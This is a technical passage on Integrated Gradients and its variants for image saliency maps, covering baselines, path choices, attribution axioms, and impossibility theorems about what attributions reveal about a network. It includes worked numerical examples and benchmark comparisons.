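Other methods use paths that depend on the network. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) points out that such a path preserves symmetry as long as interchangeable pixels have equal values all along it. But the credits for the average of two networks can come from a different path than the credits for each, so linearity generally fails.

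Salek and Enguehard claim that their version of IG satisfies all of IG's axioms and their own axiom about absolute credits. No method can satisfy them all, whether or not it uses a path. In the earlier counterexample, x₁ − x₂, completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity force credits of +1 and −1, which violate the axiom about absolute credits.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post in defence of IG, derives IG's straight-line path from changes of coordinates. The post is about hidden layers, whose activations form a vector with no natural set of axes. We can therefore rotate the axes so that one points from the baseline to the activation vector. That axis should get all the credit, because the activations differ from the baseline only along it.

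Read literally, this requirement does not single out IG, because any monotone path method applied after the rotation gives all the credit to the one coordinate that differs from the baseline. The argument works only if the path chosen in the old coordinates must also meet the requirement in the new ones. A curved path moves sideways at some point, so for some function it gives credit to a sideways direction. Only the straight line meets this stronger requirement.

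The requirement is reasonable for hidden layers but less so for pixels, because a pixel records the light at one place in the picture and few people want credits for arbitrary mixtures of pixels. The post notes that people disagree about which axioms are common sense, and one commenter rejects completeness. Without completeness, none of the first three sets of conditions singles out IG.

### What uniqueness proves

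A uniqueness theorem shows that only one method has certain properties, given a particular way of posing the problem. The Shapley value has such a theorem too, yet Sundararajan and Najmi describe several versions of it that explain the same prediction very differently. One version averages the model's output over training examples that share the known feature values, so the Shapley axioms hold for these averages but not for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of diabetes patients, and this version gave credit to seven of the ten features even though they had no effect on the model's output.

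The theorems for IG take the baseline as given, so they only partly support EG. They identify IG as the method to average but do not determine which baselines to use, and that choice can undo symmetry. Suppose a network adds the brightness of a pixel near the top of the picture to that of a pixel near the bottom, and both are 1 in the image. If the training photographs have bright skies, with average values of 0.8 at the top pixel and 0.2 at the bottom one, EG attributes 0.2 to the top pixel and 0.8 to the bottom one. This difference comes entirely from the baselines, because the network treats the two pixels identically.

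The theorems also don't show that IG's credits measure importance. None of the axioms involves the correct label or the effect of removing a pixel from the finished image. Sarpong and Commey list six axioms that IG satisfies: Sensitivity(a), Sensitivity(b), implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and symmetry preservation. The Shapley value with a single baseline also satisfies all six, but it gives the beak half the credit where IG gives it none.

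Uniqueness makes IG's errors harder to repair. With the evidence at (1, 3), any method that satisfies the conditions in the proportionality row must give the beak zero credit, although the detector depends on the beak. In the modified boat example from the previous section, the same conditions require a credit of 0.25 for the water pixel, although it has neither a local effect nor a removal effect. A method can correct either result only by violating at least one of the conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and they treat the axioms particular to IG as a guide to when it is suitable.

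## How other baselines and paths change the guarantees

The axioms don't specify a baseline, so some later methods use a different one. Others replace the straight line with a different path, and a few change how much weight each point on the path gets. Each change keeps some of IG's guarantees and loses others.

### What a baseline represents

For Sundararajan and colleagues, the baseline represents the absence of a signal, so the network's output for it should be close to zero. Erion and colleagues instead want it to represent not knowing the pixels' values. These aims can require different baselines. A picture without an animal should get a "dog" probability near 0, but someone who knows only that a picture shows a cat or a dog would put the probability at about 0.5.

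The usual baseline is a black image, chosen to represent absence, but IG then gives no credit to black pixels. With a white baseline, white pixels get no credit instead. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the maps for both baselines. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the average credit in a linear model is wᵢ × (xᵢ − 0.5), so mid-grey pixels get no credit.

In 2020, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared several other baselines, including a blurred copy of the picture that keeps the rough layout but loses the detail. A pixel in the middle of an evenly coloured area has almost the same value after blurring, so it gets almost no credit. The inside of the killer whale therefore stays dark on the map, and only its edges can light up.

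The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to black or white, whichever is further from its value. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value by at least half the range, so none gets zero credit just for matching the baseline. But in a linear model with weight 1, changing a pixel's brightness from 0.49 to 0.51, which is too small a change to see, flips its credit from −0.51 to +0.51.

A random-noise baseline gives a different map for each draw. If the noise is uniform, mid-grey pixels in a linear model get zero credit when the maps are averaged over many draws. Noise centred on the picture itself is worse, because the average baseline is then the picture (unless clipping shifts the values), so every pixel in a linear model gets zero credit on average.

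Erion and colleagues use training images as baselines because black, white or noisy images are unlike anything the network has seen. But EG evaluates the gradient along the straight line between the baseline and the input. Although both images are realistic, most of the points between them are unrealistic blends of two unrelated pictures. At the midpoint, for example, every pixel is the average of the corresponding pixels in the two images.

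*Guided Integrated Gradients* compares baselines by how well IG maps match the regions people marked in the pictures. A perfect match scores 1, and a random ranking of the pixels scores 0.5.

| Pictures | Black baseline | Average of black and white | Average of two random baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images photographs | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
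| Retinas | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

Random baselines did best on photographs and worst on retinal images, so the better choice depends on the images. The scores are also weak evidence about what the network used, because on Open Images an edge detector that doesn't use the network scored 0.606, higher than IG with any of these baselines.

### Whether EG keeps IG's axioms

Erion and colleagues write that EG satisfies the same axioms as IG. Averaging over baselines preserves implementation invariance, the dummy axiom and linearity. It also preserves affine scale invariance if we rescale the baselines along with the image. Completeness now refers to the average output over baselines, and Sensitivity(a) holds in the averaged form described earlier.

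The symmetry axiom covers only pixels with equal baseline values, which two pixels of a training photograph rarely have. Erion and colleagues argue that Expected Gradients preserves symmetry because a symmetric function of symmetric functions is itself symmetric, but their argument still needs this condition.

Lundstrom and colleagues require the two pixels to be exchangeable in the baseline distribution, which means that swapping their values in every baseline leaves the distribution of whole baseline images unchanged. To prove that this is enough, suppose that swapping pixels 1 and 2 never changes the output, and that both have the same value in the image. Then pixel 1's credit for a baseline x′ equals pixel 2's credit for the swapped version of x′. Exchangeability makes x′ and its swapped version equally likely, so the two pixels have the same average credit.

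EG can give different credit to two pixels that the network treats identically, even when both take the same baseline values equally often. Let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₃(x₁ + x₂), with image (1, 1, 1) and baselines (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), each with probability 1/2. Pixels 1 and 2 are each 0 in one baseline and 1 in the other. But pixel 3 matches pixel 1 in both baselines, so swapping the values of the first two pixels gives baselines that the distribution doesn't contain. Pixels 1 and 2 get credits of 0.5 and 0 from the first baseline, and 0 and 1 from the second, so EG gives them 0.25 and 0.5.

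A baseline of a single colour meets the condition, as does noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel. Photographs generally don't, because a pixel resembles its neighbours, and swapping two distant pixels often leaves visible specks. Adding a mirror image of every photograph doesn't help, because the collection then stays the same if we flip every photograph left to right, but not if we swap a single pair of pixels. Using realistic baselines therefore means giving up symmetry preservation for most pairs of pixels.

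However, averaging over baselines can remove a weakness of IG. Lundstrom and colleagues show that in networks with ReLUs, a tiny change to the image can change IG's credits a lot. For |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0), x₁ gets +1 at (1, 0.99) but −1 at (1, 1.01), because the lines from the baseline to these points lie on opposite sides of the kink at x₁ = x₂. If EG uses the baselines (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) instead, x₁ gets −0.23 and −0.26 at the same two points. They also prove that IG cannot jump like this if the network's gradient changes only gradually.

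### The evidence that EG works better

Erion and colleagues' benchmark on synthetic data has 60 features, with a correlation of 0.99 within some groups of three. They trained each model on 900 samples and tested it on 100. The benchmark's 18 metrics, two of which appeared earlier, differ in whether they keep or remove the top features, whether they rank features by positive, negative or absolute credit, and whether they mask a feature with its mean, a resampled value or an imputed one.

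EG scored higher than IG on 17 of the 18 metrics. Erion and colleagues report p = 0.000072 for this result, which is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. But the 18 metrics use the same data and credits, so they are far from independent, and the p-value overstates the evidence.

EG's lead on the 17 metrics is also small, typically about 2% and ranging from 0.1% to 7%. Both methods score far higher than the plain gradient on the metrics that use signed credit, where EG scores between 3.5 and 4.0 and the gradient scores close to zero.

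The design of the data may explain why EG and IG are so close. The labels are a linear function of features whose mean is zero. In a linear model, EG's credit is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, and IG with a baseline of zeros gives nearly the same number. EG's credit also equals the change in output when we replace the feature with its mean, so this kind of credit scores well by construction on metrics that mask with the mean. The benchmark contains no images, so it doesn't test whether EG's credits for pixels are more accurate than IG's.

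### Noise along the path and Guided IG

IG maps of photographs often have specks of credit far from the object. *Guided Integrated Gradients* traces part of this noise to IG's straight-line path. In one photograph, the gradient was much larger than the slope of the output along the path, so most of the gradient was perpendicular to the path. The gradients at different points on the path also resembled each other, so their perpendicular parts did not cancel when IG added them up. Irrelevant pixels then got positive and negative credits that offset each other in the total but still appeared on the map.

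Guided IG is designed to avoid steep regions. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients towards the image. It has to compute these steps one after another, whereas IG can evaluate all the points on its line at once.

Guided IG can correct some of IG's errors. In the earlier example of a boat and water with the second term multiplied by 4, IG gave the water pixel all the credit, although that pixel had no effect on the output for the finished picture. The boat pixel has the smaller gradient at the baseline, so Guided IG brightens it first. It brightens most of the water only once the boat is bright enough that the water has no effect. If we move one pixel at a time in tiny steps, the water pixel's credit falls from 1 to 0.06.

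But the same rule can take credit away from a pixel that matters. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 0.001x₁ with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1). At the baseline, the gradients are 0.001 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. The output stays at 0 until x₁ moves, so x₁ gets all the credit, 1.001, and x₂ gets none, even though setting x₂ to 0 in the image would reduce the output from 1.001 to 0.001. IG gives 0.501 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

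The example also shows that Guided IG violates linearity. For x₁x₂ alone, the pixels are interchangeable and move together, so each gets 0.5. For 0.001x₁ alone, the credits are 0.001 and 0. Linearity would therefore require credits of 0.501 and 0.5 for the sum of the two functions, but Guided IG gives 1.001 and 0.

Guided IG still satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. It also satisfies Sensitivity(a), because its path is monotone. Interchangeable pixels with equal values have equal gradients, so they get equal credit unless the software selects only some of them when it picks the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradient magnitudes.

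On ImageNet photographs, with the same network and black baseline as before, Guided IG raised the score for matching the marked regions from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina images, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the retina score to 0.863.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* reports another test, which uses paths that start at a picture, pass through two random points and return to the start. Each pixel's average credit over all round trips is zero, because every trip has a reverse that cancels it. The mean squared distance from zero was four to five times smaller for Guided IG than for IG on two networks, and 3.6 times smaller on a third. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a method that gave every pixel zero credit would get a perfect score.

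### Paths through blurred and generated images

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and gradually removes the blur. It needs no separate baseline, and its intermediate images look like out-of-focus photographs instead of dimmed ones. The path does not depend on the network, so linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom hold.

Sensitivity(a) applies only when the picture and the baseline differ in exactly one pixel. This never happens when the baseline is a blurred copy of the picture, so the axiom holds trivially. Blurring spreads brightness around without changing the total, so the pixel differences sum to zero, which is impossible if only one pixel differs.

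Blur IG does not preserve symmetry, because a pixel's path depends on its neighbours. A white pixel inside a white patch approaches its final value earlier than an isolated white pixel. If the network multiplies the two pixels' values, the pixels generally get different credits, even if they are equally bright in the picture and in the fully blurred copy. In the comparison with marked regions, Blur IG scored about the same as IG on ImageNet (0.662) and on retinas (0.830).

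Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, use the network to construct both the baseline and the path. They take a reference picture from another class, then repeatedly adjust the picture being explained so that the network's second-to-last layer responds to it more as it does to the reference. The final picture is the baseline, and the path runs from it back through the earlier adjusted pictures to the original. They object that EG compares pictures pixel by pixel, so its map for a handwritten 1 depends on where the strokes of the baseline digits are.

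Their method satisfies the dummy axiom, but it satisfies implementation invariance only for networks that agree in the hidden layer as well as the output. Doubling the response of one hidden unit and halving the weights that lead from it keeps the output the same, but it changes the distance between hidden responses and so can change the path. Symmetry preservation also requires that swapping the two pixels leave the hidden layer unchanged. The method does not guarantee linearity or Sensitivity(a), because its path depends on the network and can reverse direction.

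Zhuo and Ge illustrate their method with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3). With baseline (0, 0), IG gives x₁ all the credit. Their method uses baseline (0, 1) and gives x₂ some credit, which they consider more reasonable. But the output doesn't change if we set x₂ to its value in either baseline, or if we change x₂ slightly, so the credit is right only if we want to credit a pixel that could partly replace x₁.

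The formula that defines the method also violates completeness in this example. The output changes by 3, and integrating along the path gives credits of 2 and 1, which sum to that change. But the formula uses finite steps, and the path zigzags across the kink. It applies the full slope to each whole step, although the other pixel soon stops the output from falling. The credits therefore come to about 3 and 2, a total of about 5, however small the steps are.

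On ImageNet, the match with regions marked by people was 0.805 for IG², 0.666 for EG and 0.536 for IG. But when Zhuo and Ge deleted the top-ranked pixels, IG² and EG scored almost the same, 0.115 and 0.116 (lower is better). IG² therefore improved on EG mostly in matching the regions people marked, rather than in finding pixels whose removal changes the output.

Zhang and colleagues choose the path with a generative model that turns random noise into realistic pictures. They run the model backwards from the explained picture to a noise image and integrate the network's gradient along that path. They report that training the model to use straighter paths makes the attribution maps more consistent between training runs. They also report that the maps do about as well as those of other path methods when the top pixels are deleted.

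In the ideal, least-effort case, each path is a straight line, so the method is IG with a different baseline for each picture. The user still has to choose the reference distribution, and the resulting baseline need not represent absence or ignorance. If the reference distribution were the data distribution, the least-effort path would leave each picture unchanged, so every pixel would get zero credit. EG with the same distribution would not have this problem.

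Using standard random noise as the reference can also give surprising credits. Suppose brightness runs from −1 for black to 1 for white, and the pixels are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The reference has standard deviation 1, so the least-effort baseline for a pixel with value x is 2x. In a linear model, a pixel with weight w then gets credit w × (x − 2x) = −wx. A white pixel with a positive weight gets negative credit, even though brightening it raises the output. Real pixels are not independent, so the effect will differ in practice.

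Linearity and the dummy axiom hold because the path doesn't depend on the network being explained. Symmetry preservation holds in the ideal case if swapping the two pixels leaves both the reference and the data distribution unchanged. This condition again excludes most pairs of pixels in photographs.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* accounts for causal relations between features. Suppose x₁ causes x₂ and the network's output depends only on x₂. The dummy axiom requires zero credit for x₁, but changing x₁ in the world would change x₂ and therefore the output. A method that credits x₁ for this indirect effect violates the axiom. For photographs, we rarely know any causal relations between individual pixels.

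### Changing the weight of each point

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* draws its baselines from the straight line between an initial baseline and the image. This is equivalent to IG with the gradient at position α weighted by the probability of drawing a baseline before α. If all positions are equally likely, the weight is α, so gradients near the image get the most weight.

The credits then sum to the output at the image minus the average output along the line, rather than minus the output at the initial baseline. For the one-ReLU function at x = 2, that average is 0.75, so the credit is 0.25 instead of 1. At x = 10 the credit is only 0.05, although the output has risen from 0 to 1. This partly brings back the saturation problem that IG was designed to solve.

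Sensitivity(a) can fail. The function 4x − 3x² rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but its average between those points is also 1, so its only input gets zero credit. The method still satisfies implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and symmetry preservation.

In return, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* claims less noise. If the gradient has random, uncorrelated errors along the line, the variance of the credit falls to a third of IG's, which simulations with three functions of three variables confirmed. But when the true gradient is constant, the credit itself falls to half of IG's and its standard deviation only to 58%, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the signal.

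*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) changes how credit is divided among pixels at each step along the straight line. Pixel i gets a share of the step's change in output proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the pixel's gradient and τ is a temperature parameter. Completeness holds because the shares at each step sum to 1.

The dummy axiom fails because exp(0) is 1, not 0. With f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, an image of (1, 1), a black baseline and the recommended τ of 3, x₂ gets 42% of the credit even though the network ignores it. In a picture with 150,528 input values, an input with a gradient of 0.1 gets a share only 0.3% larger than that of an input the network ignores. As τ grows, the method approaches the useless rule that gives every pixel the same credit.

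Pixels whose effects cancel also get zero credit. For x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1), the output is constant along the line, so both pixels get zero, whereas IG gives them +1 and −1. Linearity fails because the shares are not linear in the gradient. Affine scale invariance also fails, because changing the brightness scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every gradient by 255 and makes the shares more equal.

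Myana and colleagues report that their maps are on average about 47 times more stable under small changes to the picture than the next-best method's, and match marked objects about 24% better. But a map that gives pixels nearly equal credit is almost automatically stable. On ImageNet tests that depend only on the ranking of the pixels, the average lead was 0.44%.

The table compares the variants. All of them keep implementation invariance except IG².

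| Method | Credits sum to the output minus | Sensitivity(a) | Dummy axiom | Linearity | Symmetry preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG | Average output over baselines | In its averaged form | Yes | Yes | For exchangeable pixels |
| Guided IG | Output at the baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, apart from ties in software |
| Blur IG | Output for the blurred picture | Never applies | Yes | Yes | No |
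| IG² | Output at the generated baseline (integral only) | No | Yes | No | If the hidden layer is also symmetric |
| Path-sampled IG | Average output over sampled baselines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-regularized IG | Output at the baseline | No | No | No | Yes |
| Transport paths | Output at the noise image | If the path never reverses | Yes | Yes | For exchangeable pixels, in the ideal case |

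### Whether any variant guarantees credit for important pixels

None of these variants comes with a new proof that important pixels get credit. The case for them rests mainly on benchmark scores, stability and less noise. Some weaken the lower bound that holds for IG when a pixel's slope is at least m along the straight line. Path-sampled IG with uniform sampling halves the bound. Entropy-regularized IG loses it, with x₁ − x₂ as a counterexample. For Guided IG, the bound requires the slope to be at least m along a path that we don't know in advance.

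Changing the baseline can strengthen the bound. With the maximum-distance baseline, every pixel differs from its baseline value by at least 0.5, so its credit is at least m/2 in size. Averaging the absolute IG credits from a black and a white baseline gives the same bound without the sudden changes of sign. If the slope is at least m on both lines, a pixel with brightness x gets at least mx from the black baseline and m(1 − x) from the white one, so its average is at least m/2 whatever its brightness. However, these averages no longer satisfy completeness.

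This guarantee still requires the slope to keep one sign and stay away from zero. In the bird detector min(x₁, x₂), suppose the evidence is 0.25 for the eye and 0.75 for the beak. The eye has the smaller value along the lines from both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the beak's slope is zero on both. The beak therefore gets no credit from either baseline, although setting its evidence to 0 would reduce the output from 0.25 to 0.

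## What can be inferred about a model from its attributions

People who look at a saliency map know the credits and want to infer what the network does. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of inference for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, which includes IG, EG and the Shapley value. If all we know about the network is that it belongs to a moderately rich class, no way of reading such attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing on questions about how the network behaves near the image.

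### Reading a map as a hypothesis test

The theorem applies to two practical tasks. In recourse, someone wants to know which way to change a feature, for example whether a higher income would lower their predicted probability of defaulting on a loan. In spurious-feature detection, a developer wants to know whether a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. In both cases we ask what happens to the output when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. We want to know whether the output rises or falls for recourse, and whether it changes at all for a spurious feature.

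Bilodeau and colleagues turn each question into a hypothesis test. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the pixel moves within δ, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. A test takes the attributions as input and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. (This sensitivity is unrelated to the axiom Sensitivity(a).) Each probability is calculated for the network in the class on which it is lowest.

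A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A test that rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3 for any network, so the two sum to 1. According to the theorem, the sum is at most 1 for every test that uses only complete and linear attributions.

Completeness here means the EG version, which includes a single baseline as a special case. Linearity is narrower than before and applies only when the network is a sum of functions of one pixel each, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). It requires pixel j to get the same credit as it would if the network were fⱼ alone. The earlier linearity and dummy axioms imply this, because the other terms don't depend on pixel j. This condition and completeness together imply that pixel j's credit is fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(x′ⱼ)], so all complete and linear methods agree on such sums.

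The theorem also assumes that the class of models can represent piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can, and that the baselines don't all lie within the neighbourhood in question. To see why the second assumption is needed, suppose a function f has a single input, equal to 1, with δ = 0.1 and a baseline of 0.95. A negative credit would mean that f(1) is less than f(0.95), so the output can't be rising throughout the neighbourhood. With a black baseline, this assumption holds for any pixel brighter than δ.

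### A proof with one input

For a function of one input, completeness fixes the input's credit at f(1) − f(0) when the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The credit therefore doesn't depend on the function's values between or beyond these points. It is 1 for all three functions in the table.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Behaviour between 0.9 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | Rises |
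| min(x/0.9, 1) | 0 | 1 | Constant |
| min(4x/3, 3 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | Falls |

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises near 1, and the alternative is that it falls. When the credit is 1, a test rejects the null hypothesis with some probability p. It rejects with this probability for the first function, where the null hypothesis is true, so its specificity is at most 1 − p. It also rejects with probability p for the third function, where the null hypothesis is false, so its sensitivity is at most p. Sensitivity and specificity therefore sum to at most 1. Comparing the second function with either of the others gives the same bound for tests of whether a feature is spurious.

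Functions that are identical near the input can also get very different credits. The function x + c × ReLU(0.9 − x) equals x for every input above 0.9, but its output at 0 is 0.9c. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, its credit is therefore 1 − 0.9c, which is 1 when c = 0, 0 when c = 10/9 and −1 when c = 20/9.

The same trick works on a whole photograph. Suppose the baseline is black and a pixel's brightness xⱼ is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. We can add the term c × ReLU(0.7 − xⱼ) to the output of any network. This term is zero whenever the pixel is brighter than 0.7, so the network's behavior near the photograph is unchanged. But the term lowers the pixel's credit by 0.7c and leaves all other credits the same. With one extra ReLU for each pixel that isn't nearly black, we could make the saliency map show almost any picture.

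### How often the sign is wrong

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also gives an average-case result, because a test that fails for some networks might still be right for most of them. For a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the attribution disagrees between 25% and 50% of the time with the direction in which the output changes near the input.

The proof assumes the average baseline value is zero, but the result is stated without this condition. The choice of baseline makes a large difference. One example is f(x) = ax + bx² at x = 1, where a and b are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The slope there is a + 2b.

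| Baseline | Credit | How often the credit and the slope have opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 with equal chance | a | 35% |
| 0 | a + b | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.2a + 0.36b | 1.4% |

As the baseline approaches the input, the credit divided by the distance between them approaches the slope. The error rates therefore apply only to particular families of functions and baselines, and they don't measure how often IG gets the sign wrong for trained image networks.

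The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the slope at the input is g, and the slope changes by at most K per unit of distance, the slope keeps its sign for all input changes smaller than |g|/K. The gradient therefore gives the correct answer to the recourse question for small enough changes, but it can be wrong for larger ones. For example, the third function in the first table has a slope of 4/3 at x = 0.85, but its output starts to fall once x exceeds 0.9.

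### The experiments

To test whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks to high accuracy on each of eight datasets and examined 20 test examples. On images, each feature was a single pixel. They compared the networks' behaviour with the attributions from IG and from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. For both methods, specificity and sensitivity summed to about 1, as they would for random guessing. They looked at these two rates because accuracy can be misleading. If the output is constant for 90% of the pixels, a test that always answers "constant" is right 90% of the time without using the attributions.

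On images, every other method tested also came close to chance. This makes the image results weak evidence for the theorem's explanation, since completeness and linearity can't account for the failure of methods without those properties. A single pixel has very little effect on most image classifiers, so the question may be too hard for any saliency map. People usually look at whole regions of a map, and the experiments did not test whether regions are more informative than single pixels.

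### Do the credits at least reveal removal effects?

It is partly fair to object that the theorem tests IG on a task it was not made for, since IG is meant to divide the change in output from baseline to image among the pixels. For a sum of one-pixel functions and a single baseline, IG gives pixel j a credit of fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ), which is exactly its removal effect.

But when pixels interact, the same kind of argument applies to removal effects. Each function below outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 2 at the image (1, 1).

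| Function | IG credits | Shapley values | Removal effect of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2x₁x₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The output requires both pixels in the second function, but either pixel is enough in the third. Someone who knows all the credits and the output therefore can't tell whether removing x₁ would erase the whole output or leave it unchanged. More generally, for functions of the form ax₁ + bx₁x₂ + cx₂, we can choose any two credits and any removal effect for x₁, and then solve for a, b and c. If the class contains these functions, no test based on the credits is guaranteed to beat chance at detecting removal effects either.

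### What we can infer from simpler networks

In a linear model, dividing a pixel's credit by its input multiplier gives the pixel's weight, which determines the pixel's effect everywhere. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses a formula that extends part of this result to a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where H is a smooth curve:

IGᵢ(x) = (f(x) − f(x′)) × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

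The curve affects only the total, and each pixel's share depends on the weights. If we divide each credit by its input multiplier, the results are proportional to the weights, and so is the gradient at the image. We can therefore infer the relative size of the pixels' local effects from the map, as long as the total isn't zero. The map doesn't show whether the output has already levelled off at the image, or whether it rises or falls there if H can do both.

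For a deeper network, suppose the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the image is at distance D from the baseline. Points on the line between them are on average D/2 away from the image, so the average slope on the line differs from the slope at the image by at most KD/2. If the average slope is larger than KD/2 in absolute value, it has the same sign as the slope at the image.

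This condition is hard to meet for photographs. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph differs from the baseline by 0.5, D is about 194. If those values share a total credit of 0.95 equally, the average slope for each is about 0.000013, so K would have to be below about 0.00000013.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study the role of the function class more generally. They compare all functions in the class that give the explained input its observed output with the subset that also produces the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if, with positive probability, the subset can produce fewer combinations of outputs than the full set on a random sample of other inputs.

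By this standard, the plain gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions, even those with limited steepness, because the gradient can change completely within a tiny distance. It becomes informative if the gradient's rate of change is also limited. SHAP is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

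Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and do not prove a separate theorem for IG, but their construction extends to it. Suppose f is the network and g is any other differentiable function with the same output at the image. When there are at least two pixels, a random sample almost never contains a point on the line from baseline to image. We can therefore change g to equal f in a thin tube around that line without changing it at any sampled input. The resulting function has f's IG map but g's outputs on the sample. By completeness, we can compute the output at the baseline from the map, but we could also get it by running the network once.

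Knowing that the network is accurate doesn't solve the problem. With a black baseline, the tube consists mostly of dimmed copies of one photograph. These copies may be unlike any picture in the test data, in which case two networks can be equally accurate on that data but behave differently in the tube.

### Replies and later methods

No refutation of the theorem seems to have been published. The main replies concern how much it matters in practice. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations useful as heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, but not where people need reliable conclusions. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues more generally against "explainability perfectionism", the view that we shouldn't rely on these methods until someone has defined exactly what they measure. This is a reasonable defence of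 using an attribution map to form hypotheses to test on the network.

Other papers avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness and the dummy axiom as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method for language models that learns a score for each component, and proves that the method is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score does not change what the method computes, so their sum has no meaning. Avoiding the theorem does not make a method useful, since random scores avoid it too.

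### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the network on altered inputs. To test whether a feature is spurious, we change it to random values within δ of its original value and check whether the output changes. If the output is constant over that range, the test never gives a false positive.

We can calculate how many runs are needed to find a real effect. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and that at some value within δ of the feature's original value, the output differs from the original output by at least ε. The output therefore differs from the original on a stretch of length at least ε/L, which is a fraction ε/(2Lδ) of the interval of length 2δ. The chance that n random values from the interval all miss this stretch is at most (1 − ε/(2Lδ))ⁿ. Bilodeau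 and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with a different constant.

With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the fraction is 5%, so 59 random runs find the effect with at least 95% probability. Testing 21 evenly spaced values, 0.01 apart, is certain to find it. An ordinary pixel has only 256 possible values, so we can try the other 255 and get an exact answer without knowing L.

Doing this for every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph would take about 38 million runs, far more than IG needs, and would show only the effect of changing one value at a time. Direct tests are therefore most practical for answering a specific question about a region. For example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers on X-rays. A saliency map can help us choose which regions to test.

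### Recourse conflicts with robustness

Someone seeking recourse needs a direction in which to change their features. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) treat the attributions as this direction. They call a method recourse sensitive if the direction leads towards a change that is within reach and improves the outcome enough, whenever such a change exists. They call it robust if the direction varies continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice. They prove that for essentially any measure of improvement that depends only on the outputs, there is a continuous function for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

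For example, suppose a model computes x², and a user wants to raise the output by 0.5 but can change x by at most 1. Moving left works if x is at most 0.25, and moving right works if x is at least −0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both directions would work.

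Fokkema and colleagues also consider a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The score is the squared difference between their average brightnesses. If the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero, and so is IG with a black baseline. The attribution map is then blank, even though darkening the background could get the picture accepted.

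Their example for IG itself is less convincing. For exp(−x²) with baseline 0, IG gives a credit of −0.89 at x = 1.5. A user who wants to lower the output and can move by at most 1 must move right, but the credit's negative sign, read as a direction, means left. The sign of an IG credit also depends on the input multiplier. Dividing the credit by the multiplier gives an average slope of −0.60, which correctly implies that raising x lowers the output. After this correction, the only failure is at x = 0, where the average slope is zero.

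One way around the conflict is to report several possible directions instead of one. Another is to point to the nearest acceptable input. The direction to that input varies continuously if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Few image classifiers are likely to meet this condition.

### When small changes to the image change the map

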